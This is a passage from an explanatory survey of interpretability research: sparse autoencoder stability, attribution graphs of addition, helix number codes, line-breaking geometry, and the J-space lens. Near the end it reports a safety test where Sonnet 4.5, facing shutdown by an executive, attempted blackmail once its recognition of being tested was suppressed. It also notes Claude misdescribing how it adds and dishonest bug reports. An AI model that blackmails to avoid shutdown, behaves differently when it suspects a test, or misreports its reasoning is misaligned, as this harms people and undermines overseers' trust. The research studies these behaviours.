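In the most thorough version of the experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and checked how often each dictionary entry in one reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the entries reappeared in nearly all of them, and about 10% in almost none. On average, an entry reappeared in 75% of them, well above Paulo and Belrose's figures. Part of the difference may be because they used a smaller dictionary and compared only the dictionary directions. More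 training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8%.

Removing stable entries also worsened the network's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries to compensate for their being active less often. Labels for unstable entries tended to describe fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while those for stable entries more often described phrases or topics.

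The unstable entries were not just noise, however, since their directions together occupied roughly the same region of activation space in every autoencoder. This region had fewer dimensions than the one occupied by the stable entries. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders divide the region differently, much as two surveyors might lay grids at different angles over the same field. Both grids would be correct, but their squares would not match exactly.

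A test of whether this could happen used artificial data made from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were unrelated, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the eighty almost perfectly every time. Entries for the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the autoencoders recovered information about the plane. This shows that the explanation can work, but it may not account for every unstable entry in GPT-2. The regions in GPT-2 are also much larger than a plane. Their effective size is about 60% of all the dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable entries.

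A region containing many entries may therefore sometimes be a better unit for explaining the network than a single entry. Such a region is harder to label, because a person can't identify a topic from a space of several hundred dimensions.

### Good labels for untrained networks

An untrained language model has learned nothing, so a good method should find little of interest in it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders for trained Pythia models with autoencoders for copies whose weights they had randomised in several ways. They sampled 100 entries from each autoencoder and had a language model label them and score the labels.

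The scores were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced every word in a trained model's input with a fresh random vector, so a repeated word got a different vector each time. Labels for that version scored close to chance.

The likely reason is that language itself has a sparse structure. Most words are rare, and even an untrained network turns the same word into a similar vector whenever it appears. An autoencoder can find these vectors, and a label such as "the word 'lion'" will score very well. Heap and colleagues also found that entries from the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while those from trained models responded to more varied words in later layers. Trained networks therefore contain something extra that the label scores don't measure. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not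 claiming the method finds nothing in trained networks.

Stability does better than label scores here. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomised GPT-2, most of the stable entries disappeared.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, they fixed every dictionary direction at its random starting value and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder weights. In a third, the directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of where they started. They compared these with fully trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google:

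| Test | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding single entries for known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results count against the tests more than against the autoencoders, because even the partly random versions learned something. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in new directions, and an autoencoder with a random dictionary can still learn when to use each entry. But if these versions score this well, a high score is poor evidence that the network itself uses the dictionary's directions.

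Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They combined 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about twenty active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of entries. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK found 43%. All four still reconstructed about 71% of the variation. They found the most common features but missed nearly all the rare ones, which is a problem for using them to detect dangerous but unusual behavior in a model.

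### Does there have to be one right dictionary?

Williams and colleagues reply to part of this criticism by rejecting the idea of a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level of the body. Similarly, a dictionary with one entry for chemistry and another with an entry for each element may both be correct. On this view, we should judge a dictionary by whether it helps us understand, predict and change what the network does.

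This is a good answer to the splitting of entries. It also fits Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. But researchers have to demonstrate that usefulness, and the experiments with random weights show that their usual measures can't do this. The biological comparison also doesn't justify every division. Biologists can explain how cells make up an organ, but nobody has shown how to translate the unstable entries from one random start into those from another.

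The results on the four tests are mixed. The dictionary and encoder for GPT-2 with 16,384 entries contain about 25 million numbers, while a layer of GPT-2 Small has about 7 million weights. They are therefore a longer description of the whole layer than its weights are, though the dictionary describes any single activation vector with just 64 entries. The labels predict fairly well when entries are active, but by themselves they don't predict the model's answers. Steering shows that some entries have the stated effect, but not whether another dictionary would have done equally well. The labels are easy to understand, but this may not show that they describe what the network learned, since people can also understand good labels for a network that has learned nothing. A dictionary is at best a list of parts, and researchers have to connect its entries into circuits to explain a procedure.

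### Simpler tools and simpler networks

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from a practical test of sparse autoencoders. The task was to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the activation vectors did this very well, but probes limited to a few autoencoder entries did clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

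That test removes one argument for accepting an imperfect dictionary, which is that it is useful anyway. It doesn't show that the entries are meaningless, since a probe can succeed without anyone understanding what it has detected. In December 2025 the team, led by Neel Nanda, described a broader change of direction that they called pragmatic interpretability. They would start from a concrete safety problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest method first, instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole network. Autoencoders remained one tool among several. This approach may well make models safer, but a method can succeed at such a task without providing a middle-level account.

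OpenAI researchers kept the more ambitious goal but changed the network. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they removed the parts of the model the task didn't need and examined what remained.

In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. Early in the network, one unit responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the current position, where the model predicts the matching mark.

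This account is shorter than the weights, is easy to follow, and covers parts that can do the task without the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues' account of another circuit also led to a correct prediction. The model estimated how deeply brackets were nested by averaging over the text so far, so a long enough stretch of other text should dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did.

These sparse networks need far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability. Gao and colleagues had not found a way to keep them understandable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, and had only preliminary results on using sparse networks to explain ordinary ones. So far, the clearest circuits come from models that researchers built to be explained, and an explanation of how one of these models closes a quotation may not be true of the models people use.

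## How language models add numbers and break lines

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic also traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, without first making it easier to explain. One of their simplest examples is how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working.

### Tracing influences through a replacement model

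Hidden units often respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to replace them. Like a sparse autoencoder, this network has a list of features, in this case 30 million. It takes the vector entering a layer and predicts what the hidden units in that layer and later ones will add to it, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector. The second network's features can therefore replace the hidden units in the computation, and the original model with this substitution is called the replacement model.

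An attribution graph is a diagram of how the features in the replacement model influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The researchers build and check it as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the original model, record the attention weights and keep them fixed.
2. Work out which features are active, and add a correction wherever they fail to match what the hidden units did. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
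3. Compute the influence of each active feature s on each later feature t. With attention fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up to its total input:

   `influence of s on t = strength of s × weight from s to t`

4. Remove whatever has little effect on the output, then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
5. Suppress or swap some of these groups in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

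*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. Step 4 typically removes nine tenths of the features, while the share of the behaviour that is explained falls by only 20%. Step 5 is essential because the corrections in step 2 force the replacement model to give the same output as the original, so matching outputs are not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

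### Adding 36 and 59

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". Another path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5".

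The paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so the estimate can be off by almost 5 in either direction and still lead to the right answer.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs a feature for the combination of 6 and 9, and can't go straight from the separate digits to their sum. Suppose one feature responded to every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Its total input would be a contribution from each number plus a fixed amount:

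```
total(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + b

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)
```

If the feature responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both totals on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. This is similar to the argument that no single unit can compute what networks A and B compute. The network avoids this problem by using a memorised addition table for single digits, much like the one children learn.

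When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as though it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. The effects on other features are better evidence. Suppressing either last digit shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and suppressing the size features did not disrupt the last-digit path.

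The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, as their account implies. They do not yet know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

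### A familiar explanation that was wrong

When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method, taught in schools, gives the right answer, but the graph for Claude's answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. In the school method, the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones, whereas the network's estimate of size stayed mostly intact when either number's last digit was removed.

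Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through a different process.

An explanation can therefore be short, easy to understand and right about the answers but describe the wrong procedure, as "at least one, but not both" would for network B. The familiarity of a explanation's terms is not evidence that a network uses them, although it sometimes does. For example, "6 plus 9 ends in 5" is part of both the school method and the network's.

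Researchers can make similar mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues, judging from passages of text alone, took the feature for 6 and 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5". They could correct this by plotting the feature's strength for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. There is no complete list of inputs for the features that lead a model to refuse a request, so their labels are harder to check.

### What the graphs leave out

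Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The error nodes contain some of what is missing. The features for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average reconstruction error of about 22%, and the error can be much larger on unusual text. When someone used jumbled spelling and capitals to ask for malicious code, the graph for those words consisted almost entirely of error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

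The graphs also take the attention weights as given. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later has "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. The graphs normally omit inactive features, even when the output depends on those features having been switched off.

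Finally, the replacement model may work differently from the original. For a smaller research model, Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement without corrections on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. It predicted the same next token as the original half the time. When they changed a feature, the effects in the two models were reasonably similar one layer later, but differed more with each later layer.

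### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began by studying how models store numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three openly available models with six to eight billion weights. On the same 10,000 sums, GPT-J was right 81% of the time, Pythia 77% and Llama 98%.

A Fourier transform of GPT-J's vectors for numbers found waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a steady change as numbers get larger. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a wave of period 100, because it was strong and people write numbers in base ten. They then approximated the vector for a number a as a mixture of nine quantities:

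`a,  and  cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)  for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100`

A point that moves along a line while going around a circle traces a helix, and here it goes around four circles at once. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, as in the "clock" procedure for modular addition. For 36 + 59, in fractions of a full turn:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total, ignoring full turns | What this says about the answer |
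|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | It is odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | Its last two digits are 95 |

As with modular addition, using several circles protects against small errors. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, compared with 36 degrees on the one with period 10.

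To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the new number's vector with the helix approximation of the original number's vector. This raised the score for the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a curve made from powers of the original number. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the vectors probably contain further structure.

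In GPT-J, attention copies both helices to the equals sign. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the model combines the two helices, which is the least certain part of the account. They suspect it uses the trigonometric formulas for adding angles, but researchers disagree about this step even in networks with a single layer. The sum's helix explained less in Llama than in the other two models.

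### A collection of rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked at individual hidden units. They also used GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and added two sizes of Llama 3. They tested subtraction, multiplication and division as well as addition. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 hidden units (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for the model to do most of its arithmetic.

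Many of these units respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one unit is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180. Other units respond to patterns such as an even first number. A program matched 91% of the important units to at least one type of pattern. No single pattern is enough to determine the answer, but together the units give the right answer the highest score.

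Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the units of one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because units of other types also support the right answer. Switching off units from several types that apply to a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from types that don't apply.

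The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues found slightly more relevant units for the problems Llama got wrong than for those it got right, though they had expected to find too few. For the wrong answers, the units' combined support for the correct answer was somewhat weaker on average, but the difference was too small to predict with confidence which sums the model will get wrong. They also acknowledge that they defined the types of pattern themselves, so the units may follow rules they didn't think to look for.

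### Do the three accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the models use an algorithm, and two of the three models they studied were also studied by Nikankin and colleagues.

Much of this disagreement is about the level of description. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a rule of thumb in one account and a wave of period 10 in the other. The helix describes how layers represent the numbers they pass on, while the rules describe what single units do with them. An attribution graph shows how the units' results combine on one problem. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, simple rules about the two numbers feed into more precise rules about the sum, so Ameisen and colleagues suggest replacing Nikankin's "bag of heuristics" with a "graph of heuristics". They regard the helix as complementary.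 Its shorter periods correspond roughly to the last-digit path, and its longer period and straight line correspond roughly to the estimate of size.

It is still unknown whether anything short generates all the rules, as one formula generated the 1,036 patterns for legal moves in Othello. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the inputs to GPT-J's most important units with waves of the four periods. When these approximations replaced the real values, the model kept about 75% of its performance, so the helix seems to account for much, but not all, of what these units respond to. Ameisen and colleagues found features for numbers that start with certain digits, which waves don't describe.

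Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison. They regard the choice of what to study, whether a unit, a feature or a geometric structure, as a hypothesis that researchers should test against evidence from neighbouring levels. The accounts of addition also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. All the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied treat a number below 100 as one token, but Gemma 2 9B reads each digit separately, so it must need additional steps.

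### Knowing when to start a new line

Emails, court rulings and computer code often have a fixed line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives only a list of tokens and can't see the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. (They first published the work in October 2025.)

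In one example, the line limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42, which leaves room for eight more. The word "tin" fits because it needs four characters, including the space before it. "Aluminum" needs nine, so the model should start a new line. To get this right, the model has to track the length of the current line, infer the limit from earlier lines, work out how much room is left and compare that with the length of the next word.

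Gurnee and colleagues started with an attribution graph, then picked out ten features from a dictionary of 10 million that respond to the length of the current line. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. The features' ranges overlap, much as those of InceptionV1's curve detectors do, and get wider as the line gets longer.

The overlap suggested that the features were pieces of one continuous structure. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors at each position in a line, from 1 to 150 characters, and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. In those dimensions, the 150 averages form a twisting curve, and location along the curve represents position in the line.

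A curve needs fewer dimensions than giving each of the 150 lengths its own, and it makes a particular length easier to pick out than a single straight line would. A unit that reads a position on a straight line can respond to "more than 40", but not to "about 40" alone. On a curve, a weighted sum can be high in one place and low on both sides of it, so a unit can respond to "about 40".

The model keeps the line width on a similar curve. Some attention heads compare the two by rotating one to line up with the other. In a simplified version with both on a circle, where c is the current length, w is the width and θ is the angle for one character, a head that looks for r remaining characters would compute:

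`match = cos(θ · (w − c − r))`

The match is highest when the space left on the line, w − c, equals r. With a width of 50 and 42 characters used, the best match is at r = 8. Several heads with different values of r together estimate the remaining space more precisely than any one alone.

To decide whether the next word fits, the model represents the remaining space and the word's length in nearly perpendicular directions, like the two axes of a graph. The cases where the word is too long lie on one side of a straight line in that graph, so a weighted sum can separate them from the rest.

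Removing the dimensions that contain the curve for the current length had a large effect only where the text should start a new line. Replacing the part of the vector that represents 42 characters with the average for another length changed whether the model started a new line. Gurnee and colleagues also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the attention heads involved and cause errors in the model's estimate of its position.

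### Geometry or a list of features

The ten features and the curve describe the same thing, and two or three neighbouring features are enough to locate a point on the curve quite accurately. Gurnee and colleagues prefer the geometric description because a list of features breaks the computation into many small pieces, which they call a "complexity tax". If there were ten features for the current length and ten for the width, a feature-by-feature account of how the model compares them would have to cover up to a hundred pairs, whereas the geometric account describes a rotation.

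The researchers who studied line-breaking don't recommend abandoning features. They first tried to study it without a graph and made little progress, because they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The features helped them find the right quantities. Describing the geometry takes researchers a lot of time, and works best for something people already know how to measure, such as length. Nobody knows how to lay out refusals or sarcasm along a curve.

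Churchland and Gärdenfors argued decades earlier that position in a space can carry meaning. The line-breaking study also describes operations on such positions and tests them.

Attempts to extend the result have had mixed success. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, an openly available model from Alibaba. Their tasks involved the depth of nested brackets, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found curves where the model could work out the quantity from the tokens themselves. Where it had to combine information from different places in the text or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no clear structure. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because line length is represented on a curve even though it has to be added up over many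 tokens. The results also depended on the model.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) studied line breaking in models including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A model's size alone did not determine how well it placed line breaks. Sinii and Balagansky also compared automatically written labels for position features with what those features responded to, and found that some labels did not match.

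### How well the accounts do

The full list of 30 million features is too long to summarize a model. The diagram for one prompt can be short, but only after pruning and grouping by hand, because a pruned graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The helix gives a more concise description. Kantamneni and Tegmark's approximation for 4,587 of GPT-J's units uses 27 numbers per unit, about 124,000 in all, compared with almost 19 million weights leading into those units.

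The accounts of addition predict what many features and units will respond to, and the account for Claude correctly predicted the change in the *Polymer* citation. But GPT-J gets about a fifth of its sums wrong, and neither the helix nor the rules of thumb can yet reliably predict which ones. The line-breaking account is stronger on mistakes because it led researchers to inputs that cause specific ones.

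Interventions support all of the accounts, but the kind of support differs. Inserting a helix shows that the model can use the information in it, but not how the model combines two helices. Swapping last digits or line lengths tests a more specific claim about the procedure. The claim about addition is still approximate, since the result was 91 when it should have been 92.

The size-and-last-digit account is also easy to understand, and anyone can use it to add two numbers. Reading the graph behind it takes more skill. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained person can usually get the overall picture of a graph in an hour or two, though checking that picture can take longer.

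## Putting a model's internal states into words

Attribution graphs are slow to read, so translating activation vectors directly into words would save a lot of work. Asking the model to explain itself would be even quicker, but researchers don't rely on this because the explanation can be false, as Claude's account of how it adds numbers was. Some researchers now try to translate the vectors instead, which also helps them find out how much of a model's computation can be put into words.

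### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that a model could report if a conversation called for it. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, asks what would happen if an activation vector changed slightly. The change would alter the final layer's vectors for that token and later ones, and so alter which words the model is likely to produce. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. It lists how much each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over a thousand passages of text to get one table J for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, they then compute:

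`scores for all tokens = W · J · x`

Here x is the activation vector and W is the weight matrix that normally turns the final vector into a score for every token. The words at the top of the resulting list are those that x would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later.

Averaging can hide what a direction does in a particular passage. Suppose that in a question about a spider's legs, a small push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 1 and the score for "eight" by 2. In three unrelated passages, the same push raises the score for "spider" by 1 and doesn't change the score for "eight". Averaged over the four passages, the effect is 1 for "spider" and 0.5 for "eight", so the lens links the direction with "spider", even though the push affected "eight" more in the first passage.

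Every token in the vocabulary gets a direction in this way. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough directions could reproduce almost any activation vector. The J-space contains only the vectors that are sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive coefficients. The directions work like a sparse autoencoder's dictionary in which every entry is already labeled with a word.

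The J-space part of an activation vector is the closest sum of this kind. In Sonnet 4.5 it never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The lists were mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers and mostly gave the next token in the last few.

Variation measures how large the numbers are, and a small part of a vector can have a large effect on what later layers do. So words that capture a tenth of the variation don't necessarily cover a tenth of the computation.

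### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers' lists, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". When they swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of each vector unchanged, the model answered "6". Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

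Swapping the unspoken animal took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers themselves, as we would expect if the model identifies the animal first and uses it to find the answer. If the animal swap had worked only because the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Nanda wrote at Anthropic's request, considers a subtler alternative. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might add a general "Frenchness" to something like "is a capital city" and arrive at Paris without representing France as a separate step. Nanda thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely. He replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, but on some prompts swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate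 step.

To find out whether the J-space part matters more than the rest of the vector, Gurnee and colleagues first found directions for the intermediate steps without using the lens. They averaged the activations from several prompts that implied the same unspoken concept. They then split each direction into its J-space part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of the variation, and the remainder. The table gives the results for 90 questions:

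| What they swapped | Trials that gave the expected new answer |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 60% |
| J-space part of the separately found directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The remainder therefore seems to work mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

One direction can also serve several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength. They failed most often where the original word had been weak in the J-space, particularly for numbers. The model may compute with small numbers in some other form, or the tokens' directions may poorly approximate the ones it uses.

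### What the model can do without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for tokens the model was about to produce, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning and not just its ability to say the answer. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. The model still did about as well as before at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. It became worse than the unmodified Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets.

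The model's performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working. Presumably the written steps held some of what it would otherwise have stored in the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues say they can't yet predict whether a given task will use the J-space. Anthropic's summary of the research lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that don't need it, but the model also did much worse on trivia questions without answer choices.

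The line-breaking task from the previous section is the clearest example of something outside it. When Claude only had to continue a text with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the lists, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When asked for the first letter of the number, the model answered "F" before the swap and "S" after it.

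So the model can use information without having it ready to report. People may still be able to describe that information, as they did when they found the curve that represents position in a line. The J-space is therefore a guide to what the model can put into words, but people can describe more of its internal states than that.

In another way, the J-space contains less than an explanation needs. When Opus 4.5, a larger Claude model, worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lists showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. That is good evidence about the order of the steps, but it doesn't explain how the model got 21 from 4 and 17. Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from those that find its algorithms, and puts the lens in the first group.

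A list of words also leaves out how the words are related. If it contained "dog", "cat" and "chased", a reader couldn't tell which animal did the chasing. Words longer than one token are cut short, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens for about 12,700 common words, including multi-token ones, and it recovered "blackmail". But some lists still made no sense to them, and they don't know whether the cause is noise or content they failed to recognise.

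### How much of the result is built into the method?

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes. Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher, objects in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that the J-space is little more than a measure of what a model is disposed to report. A method built from effects on output will find states that affect output, so he thinks it can't support claims about consciousness. He adds that the researchers separated the "workspace" layers from the final ones by a judgement they call somewhat post hoc. Someone else's early analysis of open models didn't show the same sharp division into three groups of layers, though Hoel notes that it wasn't an exact replication.

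His first objection is right about the simplest experiments. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" one, and the model named rugby. This is unsurprising, since they had chosen the directions for their effect on words. But choosing the "ant" direction because it makes the model more likely to say "ant" doesn't guarantee that the model will answer "6". The division into layers matters more for the comparison with the brain than for these swaps.

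A training experiment gives further evidence that models reason with representations of things they might say. If they do, teaching a model what to say when interrupted should change its behaviour even when nobody interrupts it. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone stopped it mid-task and asked. They then tested it, without interruptions, on reports about software bugs that an agent had made up. Its average score, on a scale where 1 is fully dishonest, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-space directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22.

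The size of the J-space is also open to interpretation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) suggest that the figure of 25 active concepts may be too high because several tokens can describe a single object or scene. The two neuroscientists helped develop the workspace theory and discussed the work with Anthropic before its publication. In a later test, Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, and the J-space held only about six of them at any point, with one or two in any single layer.

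The words can reveal things the model's answer doesn't. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists early on. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 out of 180. This supports the view that the words reflected recognition of a test, and shows that this recognition affected the model's behaviour. But Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that every harmful plan would show up, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space as line-breaking does. Nanda expects the lens to miss things and raise false alarms, and would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses.

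### Training a model to translate vectors

Sentences can express relations that a list of words can't. To get them, some researchers train a second language model to answer questions about the activation vectors of the first. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this task as LatentQA. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how they train the translator:

1. A commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some property, such as a goal or a personality, along with a question about that property and the right answer.
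2. The target model reads the prompt, and the researchers record its activation vectors.
3. The translator receives the vectors and the question, and training adjusts its weights to make the right answer more likely.

For example, the prompt might tell the target to talk like a pirate, and the question might be how the target will speak. The translator receives the vectors but not the prompt, so it has to get the answer from the vectors.

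This works only as far as the translator can handle vectors unlike those it was trained on. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained translators on more varied tasks and tested them on tasks very different from the training data. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training method now combines the LatentQA conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task in which the translator predicts the words before or after the ones that produced the vectors.

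Researchers can check a translator's answer when they already know what the target model has learned. For example, they can teach the target a secret word and train it to give hints without saying the word. If the translator names the word, it may have found the word itself in the target's vectors. However, the vectors also contain a lot of information about the text the target has just read or written, so the translator could have rebuilt the hints and guessed the word from them, as a person could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* identifies this as a reason why such translators are hard to evaluate. Predicting nearby words also gives the translator practice at rebuilding text.

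A fairer test would give an ordinary language model the same text and the same question. There is evidence that the translator got information from the vectors beyond what the text provides only where it does better than that model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also recommends better training conversations, vectors from several layers and several tokens at once, and text that the target model wrote itself. According to the paper, the largest improvements will probably come from replacing the exercise of predicting nearby words.

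The wording of the prompt can determine the answer. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model received activation vectors from scientific documents without being specially trained to read them. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. A prompt that introduced a scientific abstract and left the model to continue it produced some information about the topic. This method was still weak, and 100 of 500 attempts ended in repetition. The researchers wanted to compare it with LatentQA but couldn't reproduce LatentQA from its released code and model.

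### Checking a sentence by rebuilding the vector

Another approach, the natural-language autoencoder, doesn't require questions with known answers. One model describes an activation vector in words, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction. The description takes the place of the list of strengths in a sparse autoencoder.

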